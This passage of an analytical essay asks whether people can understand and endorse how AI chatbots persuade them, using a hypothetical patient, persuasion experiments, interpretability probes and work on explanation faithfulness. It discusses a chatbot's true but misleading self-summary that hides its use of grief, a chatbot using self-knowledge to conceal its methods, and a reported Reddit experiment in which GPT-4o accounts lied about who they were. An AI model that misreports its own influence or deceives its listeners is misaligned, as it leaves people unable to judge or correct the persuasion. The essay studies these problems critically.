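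The claims are only the part of the method that Ana sees. A persuader might write a hundred drafts of each message, score them with a program that predicts agreement, and send the highest-scoring one. Over six turns, that makes 600 drafts. At eighty words each, they total 48,000 words, the length of a short novel. Ana could follow every sentence, but she couldn't compare all the drafts during the conversation. Deutsch's universal explainer couldn't either, because the limit is time.

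The game of Go offers some evidence about how well people manage many comprehensible things at once. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly the unsettled parts of the board depended on one another in professional games from 1980 to 2026. When this dependence is high, a move in one corner can change the prospects of several groups elsewhere. The dependence began to rise after 2008, jumped after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a top professional in 2016, and has stayed high. Modern professionals now accept positions with nearly as much of it as a strong engine does. But while a game is still undecided, their error rate climbs as the number of fights grows, whereas the error rates of competing AI engines seem to stay low.

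The study is observational, and the rise started too early for AlphaGo to be its only cause. Still, it illustrates that "within human understanding" can refer either to understanding something or to handling it well. Professionals evidently understand these positions well enough to seek them out, but they handle them worse than machines do. Someone who had studied a persuader's techniques at leisure might likewise understand them but struggle to handle all of them in one evening.

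### Facts Ana cannot observe in herself

The remaining kind of incomprehensibility comes from regularities that nobody has put into words, even though they involve no strange ideas, long rules or large numbers. For example, patients may be more willing to try a drug when they have just talked about a parent. The chatbot could have learned this in training from thousands of conversations. Ana would understand it immediately if somebody told her, but she couldn't confirm it by introspection. People are often wrong about what moved them, and to her, asking about her mother simply seemed kind.

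People who know us well exploit such facts too. Ana's sister may know that Ana agrees to things when she is tired. But her sister has only one lifetime of observing Ana, who has had just as long to observe her. A system trained on other people's conversations can use patterns that no acquaintance would have noticed, and Ana knows nothing comparable about the system. Yampolskiy adds that an AI could fit its *explanations* to the mental limits of particular people, in which case asking the chatbot about its methods would expose Ana to more persuasion tailored to her.

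The health service could run an experiment to find out more than Ana can. Suppose it randomly assigns 2,000 similar patients to two equal groups, and the chatbot asks only one group about their parents. In that group 360 patients agree to the drug, and in the other 300 do. The question has raised agreement by 60 in a thousand. Ana can understand this fact about the method and have a view on it, and she might well consider it material.

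These results don show whether the question changed Ana's own decision. If it put nobody off, then 60 of the 360 who agreed, or one in six, would have refused without it. But it may have put some people off while winning others over. In the extreme case, it put off all 300 people who would have agreed anyway, and all 360 who agreed did so because of it. From these results alone, the chance that the question made the difference for a patient who agreed could be anything from one in six to certainty. Finer comparisons, for instance among people with Ana's history, might narrow the range, but no experiment can return Ana to how she was before the conversation and repeat it without the question.

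## How far the methods of today's AI persuaders can be described

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran much larger experiments of this kind on political opinions, reported in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. In them, 76,977 adults in the UK each talked with one of 19 language models, which had instructions to persuade the person of a position on one of 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The models differed in size, training and instructions, so the researchers could see which differences changed people's opinions more.

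Of eight strategies, giving facts and evidence worked best. A model told to do this moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as possible. Deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about people's own experience and listens without judging, was less effective than simply telling the model to be persuasive. The question about Ana's mother resembles deep canvassing, so if persuasion works similarly in medicine and politics, the stroke figures may have persuaded Ana more than the question did. Giving the model personal information about the listener added less than half a point.

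Some of the largest gains in persuasiveness came from further training. The researchers trained a second model, a reward model, on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the listener's opinion. At each turn the persuader drafted 12 or 20 replies, and the listener saw only the one predicted to shift their opinion most. This increased the opinion shift one small model produced from about 6 points to about 9, level with a much larger commercial model. Training models to imitate some 9,000 of the most successful conversations made no measurable difference.

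Most changes that increased persuasion also increased claim density. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and claim density explained 44 per cent of the variation in persuasion between conditions, or 75 per cent among models trained by commercial developers. Accuracy tended to fall at the same time. When one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. But the false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues instructed a model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

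### Against expert humans

That research compared AI systems with each other. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared them with people, in four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. The AI systems were leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to give information. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. A typical conversation on a policy issue took six turns and 14 minutes, and the researchers measured its effect against that of a non-political chat.

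| Human persuaders | Who they were | Points by which they moved people | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 online survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 fundraisers, typically with about 10,000 career conversations each | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 top performers from a tournament of 1,154 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 semifinalists or better at major championships, four of them world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

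The debaters chose the issues, did an average of eight hours of paid research each, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. An average could hide a few exceptional debaters, so the researchers also estimated each debater's effect separately. None of these estimates exceeded the AI's.

In the last experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers from a fundraising firm asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the firm had raised more than £800,000. Compared with the non-political chat, the AI raised an extra 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence.

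The effects on opinion mostly wore off. When the researchers surveyed people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. This is less reassuring in Ana's case, because she could start the tablets the next morning, before the effect wore off.

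### Showing the debaters how it was done

Forty-three of the debaters came back for what was in effect a test of whether experts can learn the AI's methods. Over two four-hour sessions, they used a coaching tool that let them talk to the AI that had beaten them and see its instructions. They could also review their old conversations, see how far each had moved the other person, and pick any moment to find out what the AI would have said there. This was more disclosure than any patient is likely to get. It covered the instructions, the strategy and only part of the selection, because the debaters learned what the AI would have said but not why. They then argued the same issues again.

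After the coaching, they wrote messages that were 19 per cent longer and their conversations contained 54 per cent more checkable claims, but they did not become significantly more persuasive. The estimated gain was 1.0 point, with a margin of error from a loss of 0.5 to a gain of 2.5. The AI still led them by 4.1 points, down from 6.0 on the same measure before the coaching.

The debaters may have understood the method, since they changed in the right direction, but the change was small. The 54 per cent increase comes to 1.6 extra claims per conversation, which implies that they went from about three claims to about four and a half, while the AI made about 37.

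They could hardly have made that many, because a coached debater took 110 seconds to write a 59-word message, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. At that pace, a debater would need about nine minutes to write a message as long as the AI's. The platform also stopped debaters from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply, so the experiment doesn't show what they could do with good prepared paragraphs.

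Hackenburg and colleagues also limited the AI to messages of about 55 words, sent after about 92 seconds. Its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, give or take about 1.7. The model kept whatever rhetorical skill it had and lost only its length and speed, yet it was no more persuasive than a very good human.

As in Go, understanding a method is different from being able to carry it out. Only understanding matters for endorsement, since Ana isn't expected to out-argue the chatbot, so the debaters' failure to catch up with it is weak evidence that she couldn't follow what it does. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves did improve, but they were solving puzzles, where typing speed doesn't matter as it does in the debates.

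The experiment is also weak evidence that the debaters *did* understand, because it measured how well they persuaded, not what they had grasped. A better test would have them predict which of several messages the AI would send next, or which would persuade a given listener most. The slowed-down AI still made about twelve claims per conversation, more than twice as many as the coached debaters, yet only tied with them. If making claims were the whole method, the AI should have won, so the debaters must have got more out of each claim or done something else well that a count of claims doesn't measure.

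### What the number of claims explains

Ana could easily understand the explanation "It persuades by making a great many factual claims", and it fits the data well. Across 13 conditions, some with human persuaders and some with AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues found no significant remaining difference in persuasive effect between humans and AI.

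That 89 per cent describes averages, each taken over hundreds of conversations. Averaging removes most of the differences between listeners, so nobody could predict Ana's decision nearly that accurately by counting the claims she heard. The conditions also differed in other ways. Slowing the AI down lowered people's ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by nearly 12 points each, and also lowered their enjoyment and their sense of being understood by more than 6.

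Even if volume is the cause, it could work in at least three ways, and the researchers say their data can't distinguish them. Each claim might add a little to the case. More claims might make it more likely that the listener hears the one argument that appeals to them. Or people might take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, whatever the arguments are.

Ana could reasonably judge these three explanations differently. If each claim added some weight, she was responding to evidence in roughly the ordinary way. If only one of the 37 claims suited her, the other 36 were attempts to find it, which she might think clumsy but fair. If the number of claims impressed her, their content hardly mattered, and she has a complaint similar to that of the car buyers who paid too much for a radio. Which explanation is true is a material detail that she would need to reach a verdict,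 and the best-supported account of how AI persuades leaves it out.

Nor does the account identify the claim that moved her. An experiment could remove one claim from the chatbot's repertoire and compare the results, but the effect would be tiny. Suppose that a claim is worth 0.3 points, as the earlier experiments suggest, and that people's ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

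2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² ÷ 0.3² ≈ 70,000

That is nearly as many for one group as in all the 2025 experiments combined, and the comparison needs two groups for every claim. The comparison would also give only an average effect, like the experiment with the question about parents.

Asking people what persuaded them takes much less work. *Just the Facts* (2026), which examines AI conversations that reduce belief in conspiracy theories, asked 584 people whose belief had fallen. They overwhelmingly credited facts, evidence and logic fitted to what they had said, and far fewer mentioned the AI's trustworthiness or expertise. Their answers agree with the claim counts. But people's impressions of a persuader may be too general to pick out a method. After the donation experiment, participants rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven tactics the researchers asked about, including emotional appeals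 and anticipated regret. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these uniform ratings may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced.

People are no better at noticing when the facts are wrong. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation barely correlated with listeners' sense that the other party had lied or made things up (r = 0.05, where 0 is no correlation and 1 is a perfect one). Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with listeners feeling they had learned a lot. A listener can understand each of the 37 claims and still feel well informed by false ones.

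The explanation also seems to work for opinions but not for actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), how much people felt they had learned predicted, across conditions, how far their attitudes changed (r = 0.85) but not whether they acted (r = −0.16, statistically indistinguishable from zero). Instructions to give information about the issue were among the best for changing attitudes and the worst for getting people to act, for example by signing a petition. The later donation experiment therefore used a narrower kind of information, about what each donation achieves. Ana decided to take a drug, so the number of claims she heard may explain why her opinion of the tablets improved but not why she agreed to take them.

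### Looking inside the text and the network

Other researchers have tried to describe persuasion in more detail than a count of claims allows. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion Index*, score a text on 15 dimensions, such as evidence, politeness and urgency, using 55 features that anyone can trace back to particular words. For many of these, a program counts the matching words and phrases per hundred words, r, and turns the count into a score between 0 and 1:

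score = 1 − e^(−0.5r)

Two matches per hundred words give a score of about 0.63, and further matches add less and less. The index can draw attention to things a listener would miss. Its entry for politeness cites research finding that people comply more often when a speaker acknowledges their freedom to refuse. Ana's chatbot did this when it said the decision was hers.

The index only partly explains why persuasion succeeds, though. On one collection, it correctly predicted which of two arguments people would call more convincing 78 per cent of the time. On another, it correctly predicted whether readers' attitudes had changed only 53 per cent of the time. About a third of those readers had changed their minds, so always guessing "not persuaded" would have been right more often. The main reason, as Gong and colleagues acknowledge, is that a text doesn't contain the reader's earlier opinions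 or relationship with the writer. Their word lists also miss irony and arguments that run across several sentences. A chatbot that brings up Ana's mother early and returns to the subject just before asking for a decision would probably score much the same as one that mentions her twice in passing.

Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, looked at the numbers inside a network instead. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity. If h is the list of numbers active in the network at some point in a conversation, the probe computes

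p = softmax(Wh + b)

where W and b are weights learned from labelled examples, and softmax turns the results into probabilities. One probe estimated whether the listener was being persuaded, and another whether the persuader was appealing to logic, emotion or credibility. About a hundred examples of each label were enough to train them. In conversations where people asked each other to give to charity, the persuasion probe's estimate dropped sharply at the point where a listener refused. It also rose when somebody said "Have a nice day!", apparently because it confused friendliness with agreement.

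The probe read the activity of a small model, Llama-3.2-3b, as it processed transcripts of charity conversations between humans. It therefore detected what a model registers when it reads about persuasion, not the mechanism of the persuader. Jaipersaud and colleagues expect probes to be most useful on a model that is itself persuading, and there is no obvious obstacle to this for anyone with access to the model's internals. The labels would still be a problem. When GPT-4 and a human annotator labelled the strategies in the charity conversations, their agreement was 0.33 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If careful readers can't agree whether a sentence appeals to logic or to credibility, Ana won't learn much from a probe that reproduces their labels.

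More recent work does trace a mechanism, but in models that are being persuaded rather than in a model persuading someone like Ana. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) examines models that answer a multiple-choice question correctly until someone argues for a wrong answer. It attributes the change to the persuasive passage redirecting a few attention heads, which are components that carry information from one part of a text to another. So researchers can sometimes find the parts responsible when a model changes its answer to a multiple-choice question. Explaining why a model brought up a patient's mother in open conversation is much harder, and there is no comparable account of how the persuasion worked within Ana herself.

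### Whether the lead holds outside the laboratory

All this evidence about method comes from experiments, and some writers doubt that the systems tested are superhuman. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, places current AI somewhere between the median human and the median professional. Linch accepts the laboratory results but counts much more as persuasion, including building relationships, capturing attention and inventing ideologies, so part of the disagreement is about what "persuasion" means. Linch also points out that the donation experiment involved fractions of a pound, which may be weak evidence about larger gifts.

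Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if campaigns and intelligence agencies had superhuman persuaders, the effects would be visible by now. American campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements before the 2026 midterm elections. Republicans accounted for about 90 per cent of this spending and did worse than the polls had predicted. When one campaign used AI chatbots to text voters, 1.7 per cent replied. Participants in experiments, by contrast, have agreed in advance to pay attention. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, likewise thinks that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once you have it.

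These facts are good evidence about reach but poor evidence about what happens once a conversation begins. Advertisements aren't conversations, and polls can be wrong for many reasons. Even if every voter who replied to that campaign's chatbots had moved by the full 12.9 points measured in the laboratory, the average shift across everyone the campaign texted would have been about 0.2 points, far too small to distinguish from no effect in an election result.

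Some field evidence points the other way. Linch describes a covert experiment in which researchers from Zurich let GPT-4o post on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Its accounts did better than 98 per cent of the human users. They also lied freely about who they were, with one posing as a trauma counsellor. The readers weren't paid participants, though they had come to the forum to hear arguments. The tidy account based on factual claims describes persuaders working under researchers' instructions. A persuader with other instructions might rely on lies like these, such as an invented life story.

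The doubts about reach don't help Ana, because she answers messages from her health service. A better reason for caution in her case is that the human persuaders in the experiments were all strangers to the people they talked to. Hackenburg and colleagues note that AI's advantage may not extend to persuaders the audience already knows and trusts, so Ana's own doctor might well do better than any chatbot. The experiments justify calling AI systems "superhuman" in text conversations with willing strangers about policy and small donations, but none of the participants were deciding whether to take a drug.

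### What can be described now

The aim and the instructions are the easiest to describe, at least for someone with access to the system. In the experiments, the researchers set the aim and published the exact instructions, and a health service could do the same. But training can make the stated aim an incomplete description of what the system does. The reward model in the 2025 experiments ranked replies by how far they would shift opinion, and using it made a slightly larger share of the smaller models' claims false.

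The strategy of current persuaders can be described in ordinary words as giving a lot of relevant-sounding facts quickly. Outsiders have to take much of this on trust, because Hackenburg and colleagues released only 24 example conversations. They withheld the rest partly to protect personal data and partly because transcripts that show how much each listener's views changed could be used to train better persuaders. Publishing a full description of a persuasive method also helps others copy it to some extent.

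An operator can describe selection only in part. When a reward model picks the message, the operator could show Ana the nineteen drafts she never saw, each with its predicted effect. That would be more than any doctor could show her, and she might object to some of the drafts. But she still wouldn't know why the winning message scored highest, because the reward model is another opaque network. A chatbot that writes one reply at a time has no rejected drafts to show. Almost nothing researchers can currently say about the mechanism applies to an actual conversation like hers.

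A stronger persuader might be easier to describe. Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, argues that the simplest way to persuade people is to find something that really is in their interest and show them true evidence of it. An AI could be superhumanly good at finding actions that benefit both the listener and the AI's operator. Ana could then inspect every reason she was given, and the reasons would be good. But suppose three treatments would each help her, and the chatbot argues truthfully for the one that earns its operator the most. She would need to know which treatments it passed over and what aim guided the selection.

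AI persuaders could also improve mainly by getting better at selecting among drafts, which would make their methods harder to describe. The 2025 reward model chose only between drafts written under the same strategy, and Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues expect that one free to choose across strategies would do better. The choice could also depend on signals the listener doesn't know about. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes a chatbot that adapted to people's physiological signals, at first without their knowledge. Participants rated it as more persuasive when the sensing was on, and its logged conversations were shorter and contained fewer questions. From a single conversation, a listener couldn't tell whether the chatbot had stopped asking questions because of their pulse or because it had no more to ask.

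## What a short explanation leaves out

"It gives people a lot of facts quickly" uses eight words to summarise thousands of conversations and a network of billions of numbers. Any description of the method that Ana could read would be compressed in this way, replacing the full account of what produced the behaviour with a shorter one from which nobody could recover the rest. Whether this does harm depends on what is left out.

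An explanation is faithful if it states what actually produced the behaviour, and plausible if its audience finds it convincing. A short explanation can be one without the other. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) gives the example of a system whose explanations are written by a separate component, trained on explanations written by people. This training teaches the component what people's explanations look like, but doesn't guarantee that its sentences match what the rest of the system computed. The paper warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation "may be the worst-case scenario" when the explanation has legal consequences.

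Ana can tell immediately whether an explanation convinces her, but even specialists struggle to tell whether it is faithful. Nobody can observe a model's decision-making directly, so researchers use indirect tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that conclusions from these tests can vary across tasks and models.

### Whether every short explanation is wrong

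One well-known argument implies that Ana should not trust any short explanation of an opaque system. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, criticises the practice of explaining an opaque model, or black box, by building a second, simpler model that imitates it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An explanation of a black box is a simpler model that imitates its behaviour.
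2. If the imitation were perfect, it could replace the black box, and nobody would need the original.
3. So if people do need the black box, the explanation must differ from it for some inputs.
4. Where the two differ, the explanation is wrong, and people can't be certain which cases those are.
5. So people can't trust the explanation, or trust the black box because of it.

Rudin points out that an explanation which agrees with the black box 90 per cent of the time is wrong the other 10 per cent.

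Rao proves that any explanation simpler than a model's own shortest exact description must differ from the model somewhere, which is close to the third step. This doesn't rule out every short explanation, because a network may be a needlessly long way of writing down a simple rule. But nobody expects an exact account of a chatbot to be short enough for Ana to read in one sitting.

The last step is weaker, because an explanation can contain errors that don't affect anything Ana needs to know. Rao distinguishes an explanation's average error from its worst error. Suppose a summary of the chatbot's method is right for every patient except the one in fifty who has lost a parent to heart disease. Its average error is 2 per cent, but it is always wrong for those patients. The health service could truthfully advertise the summary as 98 per cent accurate, but a bereaved patient who relied on that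 figure would be badly misled.

Rudin's more serious objection is that an explanation can predict what a model does and still be wrong about why. A model might use age and criminal history to predict whether people leaving prison will be arrested again. Both are correlated with race in the data Rudin discusses, so a second model built to imitate the first could use race and make much the same predictions. Someone might then tell a prisoner, "It predicts you will be arrested because you are black", although the original model never used race. Rudin would call such imitations "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. Similarly, a program might correctly predict which patients the chatbot will ask about their parents without showing why it asks them.

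Rudin's remedy is to use models that people can read in the first place. This seems to work for predicting arrests, where three rules about age and past crimes are as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial system that needs more than 130 pieces of information. Three rules can't replace a chatbot that discusses blood pressure, but the health service could use a leaflet or a fixed script, and its writer could give a reason for every sentence. If the script worked nearly as well as the chatbot, Rudin's argument would be a good reason to prefer it. The choice is harder if the chatbot persuades many more people to take a drug that helps them.

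### Falsehoods that help people understand

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, accepts that these explanations work differently from the black box and sometimes disagree with it, but argues that they can still give real understanding. Fleisher draws on work by the philosophers Catherine Elgin and Angela Potochnik on idealisations, which are deliberate falsehoods in scientific models. The ideal gas law, for example, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas as if its molecules took up negligible space and never attracted one another. No real molecules behave this way, but the law is roughly accurate in a wide range of conditions, and students who learn it understand gases better.

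Potochnik discusses a more extreme case, a model of why vampire bats share food with hungry neighbours. The model treats the bats as an infinite population that reproduces asexually. These false assumptions remove chance and sexual inheritance, which makes it easier to see how bats benefit over time from returning favours.

Fleisher thinks LIME, a popular method for explaining AI decisions, works in a similar way. To explain why a black box refused a loan, LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the application, records the black box's decision on each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The sum may correctly show that a slightly higher income would have changed the answer, even though the black box doesn't compute that sum. In one case, LIME revealed that a system for telling wolves from huskies was relying on the snow in the background.

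Some simplifications mislead people, though. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, contrasts the gas law with a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the model let nitrogen from roads spread only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This put too much of the blame on farms, and the model no longer includes the shortcut. Sullivan borrows the philosopher Michael Strevens's rule that an idealisation should distort only what makes no difference to the thing it explains. One way to apply the rule is to remove everything the explanation treats as irrelevant and see whether the black box still reaches the same decision.

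People who read the gas law also mostly know where it is false. As Sullivan points out, many people who receive explanations of AI don't have that advantage. If Ana reads that the chatbot gave her facts, she can't tell from the sentence that it is a simplification.

Fleisher's defence doesn't cover every summary Ana might receive. Fleisher holds that when someone is owed a justification, the reasons given must be true and the person must be able to understand them. A bank that blames a refusal on low income has failed the applicant if something else drove the decision. If Ana is likewise owed an account of how the chatbot persuaded her, the account can leave out a great deal as long as it isn't wrong about the main reason.

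### Thirty-eight messages and two others

Strevens's rule needs adapting for Ana's case, because a detail might make a difference to her decision to take the drug or to her judgment of how the chatbot influenced her. The stroke figures may have changed her mind about the drug without giving her anything to object to. But suppose the chatbot was ready to tell her how frightened her daughter would be of losing her, and didn't because Ana agreed first. The unsent message had no effect on her decision, but learning about it might turn her against the whole conversation.

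The explanation is there to help Ana decide whether to endorse the influence, so it must not leave out a material detail, a standard that has a relative in the law on medical consent. Let V(x) be the verdict Ana would reach if x were all she knew about the method, F the full account and S a summary. The summary serves its purpose if

V(S) = V(F)

and an omitted detail d is material if

V(S + d) ≠ V(S).

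In a longer version of Ana's case, the chatbot sends her forty messages over two weeks. Thirty-eight give facts about heart disease, and two bring up her father, who died of a heart attack. Her willingness to take the drug rises from 20 to 70 on a scale of 100, and the two messages about her father account for 30 of those 50 points. When she asks how the chatbot persuaded her, it says that it gave her facts about heart disease and doesn't mention the messages about her father.

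| | Facts about heart disease | Her father's death |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 38 (95 per cent) | 2 (5 per cent) |
| Change in her willingness | 20 points (40 per cent) | 30 points (60 per cent) |
| Average effect of one message | about 0.5 points | 15 points |

The summary is true, but it is 95 per cent accurate if one counts messages and only 40 per cent if one counts effects. Ana read both messages about her father, but she doesn't know how much they mattered. She may even have suspected that his death persuaded her, and the summary would give her a reason to drop the idea. If she is content to be persuaded by facts but not by her grief, the summary leaves out the one detail that matters. Adding "but your father's death is mostly what persuaded you" would take only nine words, so the fault isn't that the summary is short.

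Even the 60 per cent figure is a simplification, because it assumes the effects add up. Suppose the facts alone would have moved Ana by 20 points and the two messages alone by 10, but all forty together moved her by 50, because thinking about her father made her take the facts seriously. Removing the two messages would reduce the shift by 30 of the 50 points, or 60 per cent. Sending them alone would have moved her by only 10 points, or 20 per cent. SHAP, another popular explanation method, would average the two results and attribute 40 per cent of the shift to the two messages.

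All three percentages are correct answers to different questions. Ana probably wants to know whether she would have agreed without the messages about her father. If she takes the drug only when her willingness is above 50, she would not have agreed, because the facts alone would have brought her to 40. The two messages alone would have brought her to 30. She needed both the facts and the messages, so "your grief persuaded you" would be an incomplete summary too.

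### Predicting what Ana would object to

To choose what to leave out, the health service has to predict how Ana would judge details she hasn't heard. It could show the full details to a thousand other patients and include any detail that changes the verdict of at least 5 per cent of them. If only thirty patients object to the use of a parent's death, the summary would omit it and mislead those thirty, and Ana may well resemble them. She could ask questions, but she wouldn't know what to ask unless she already suspected something.

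Accurate predictions would also help a dishonest persuader. A system that can predict which detail would make Ana object can put that detail in the first sentence or leave it out. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) argues that plausibility is best seen as an incentive of whoever gives the explanation, and that pursuing it is therefore an ethical issue. If the chatbot's operator counts Ana's endorsement as a success, it has a reason to prefer the summary she will like. This would be a problem even if models could report their own behaviour accurately, because an accurate report still has to leave things out.

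### Why a short explanation can feel complete

Ana may not notice that anything is missing, because people tend to overestimate how well they understand the way things work. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the original experiments by Rozenblit and Keil, in which people rated their understanding of 48 items, such as zippers and can openers, on a seven-point scale. After writing step-by-step explanations of four of them, people rated their understanding lower. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or recipes.

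*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* discusses one possible cause, which is that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts make it work. Ana could easily make a similar mistake with "The chatbot gives people facts" by taking a description of what the chatbot does for an explanation of how that changed her mind.

*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) compared four ways of explaining a machine-learning model. With the explanations they found easiest, people understood the stated content well but the unstated content badly. They found a description of the model's architecture hard to understand and lacking in detail, although it contained more information. A reader can therefore find an explanation easy and still be wrong about what it omits. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025)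 proposes giving people explanations that complement one another. Ana might get one summary that counts messages and another that estimates effects, and their disagreement would at least show her that there was something to ask about.

Another remedy is to have people apply what they think they understand. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, describes research in which people consistently rated their understanding of an AI system lower after they had to apply it. Before asking for Ana's verdict, the health service could ask her whether she would have agreed if the chatbot had never mentioned her father. If the summary leads her to answer yes, it has misled her, even if she found it clear.

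The illusion may be less specific than it first appeared. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments in which people who tried to explain one thing, such as how snow forms, also lowered their ratings of how well they understood unrelated things, such as zippers. Even people who only copied out a description of a room lowered their ratings, by about half as much as those who explained a device. So part of the effect may come from answering the same question twice, and the rest may be general overconfidence. Lower ratings also don't mean better understanding, since Ana could become much humbler without learning anything about her father's part in the decision. An incomplete explanation isn't in itself an illusion. Heck observes in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* (2026) that scientific explanations are always incomplete, and Ana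 is under no illusion if she knows that hers is too.

A feeling of understanding could also stop her from finding out more. Nguyen argues in *The seductions of clarity* that people can't investigate everything, so they need some signal that they have thought enough, and they often rely on a feeling of clarity. That feeling is unreliable, since people are more inclined to believe a statement just because it is in a legible font. Someone who wants to end an inquiry early can therefore try to produce the feeling without the understanding. Manipulators have an advantage over honest explainers, because they can make their account satisfying without worrying about whether it is true.

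Nguyen's main examples are conspiracy theories and the simple scores that institutions use to measure complicated things, such as grade averages. A faithfulness score for Ana's summary could have the same effect. "95 per cent accurate" sounds conclusive, and few patients would think to ask whether the figure is a percentage of messages or of effects.

Nguyen presents the argument as a plausible hypothesis that needs more empirical investigation. He advises people to grow suspicious of ideas that are too pleasant and effortless, much as they have learned to be wary of snacks that are a little too delicious. But a good summary of the chatbot's method would also be clear, so clarity is weak evidence that anyone is manipulating Ana, and at most gives her a reason to ask one more question.

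### Details that matter only together

Even if Ana ignores the feeling of clarity and asks about the omitted details one at a time, she could miss something important. Suppose the chatbot first wrote to her on the anniversary of her father's death, which she took for a coincidence, and that the summary leaves out three facts:

- Her medical record includes the date of her father's death.
- The health service's software contacts each patient on the day when it predicts that the patient is most likely to agree.
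- Patients agree more often around the anniversary of a parent's death.

None of these facts would change Ana's verdict by itself. Medical records contain family history, reminders work better on some days than others, and grief affects people's decisions. Two of the facts wouldn't be enough either. Without the date, the software couldn't have known about the anniversary. If it didn't choose the day, the timing was a coincidence. If anniversaries had no effect on agreement, it had no reason to choose that one. But the three facts together strongly suggest that the chatbot wrote to her that day because she was grieving, and she might object to that very much.

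A health service that checked each omitted detail separately would therefore approve a summary that misleads Ana. The standard has to apply to combinations of details, and twenty omitted details form 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three and more than a million combinations in total. Comparing the summary with the full account would avoid the need to check each combination, but Ana can't read the full account. Someone has to work out for her what the details mean together, although the result may be short, such as "We wrote to you that day because grieving people agree more often."

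Details can also add up without being connected like this. Ana probably wouldn't care if the chatbot left out one minor drawback of the drug, but if it left out all twelve drawbacks on its approved list, each of them minor, she might reasonably feel she had heard only one side.

In other cases, one omitted detail cancels another. Suppose that Ana had once asked the health service to remind her of her father if she ever refused treatment. She would object if she learned only that the chatbot had used his death to persuade her, but she would withdraw the objection if she then learned about her request. A summary that omits both facts leads her to the same verdict as the full account, so it passes the test V(S) = V(F). But she reaches that verdict without considering what she would most want to consider. A stricter standard would require that no further true details could change her verdict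 once she had read the summary. The summary would then have to include both facts, but this standard would also make summaries longer, because they would have to include any fact she needs to avoid being misled by another.

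## Whether the persuader's own explanation can be trusted

The chatbot is the obvious one to ask, because it has the whole conversation on record, can keep answering questions, and can fit its answers to what Ana already knows. But it may not know how it persuaded her. Its explanation also comes from a system that is good at changing her mind, so she might accept it for the same reasons she accepted the tablets. Both problems would have to be solved, since a chatbot that knew its own methods perfectly could use that knowledge to hide them, and one with nothing to hide could still be wrong.

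### What people know about their own reasons

Human persuaders don't know themselves perfectly either. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson report asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. The shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. None of them gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had influenced them when the interviewer suggested it.

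Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explaining a choice often infer what would normally cause such a choice instead of looking inward, and they are right when the usual cause happens to be the real one. In several of the studies, observers who had only heard the situation described guessed much the same reasons as the people who had been in it. One can object that the shoppers who chose among identical pairs of stockings gave a correct but incomplete reason. If the last pair they handled seemed smoother, that was why they chose it, and they missed only what made it seem smoother.

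A doctor who asked about Ana's mother might likewise explain the question as sympathy, when it was partly a habit that tends to get patients to agree. So it would be unfair to demand complete self-knowledge of the chatbot, but it is fair to ask whether its explanation of itself is any better than a well-informed outsider's guess.

### What models write about their reasoning

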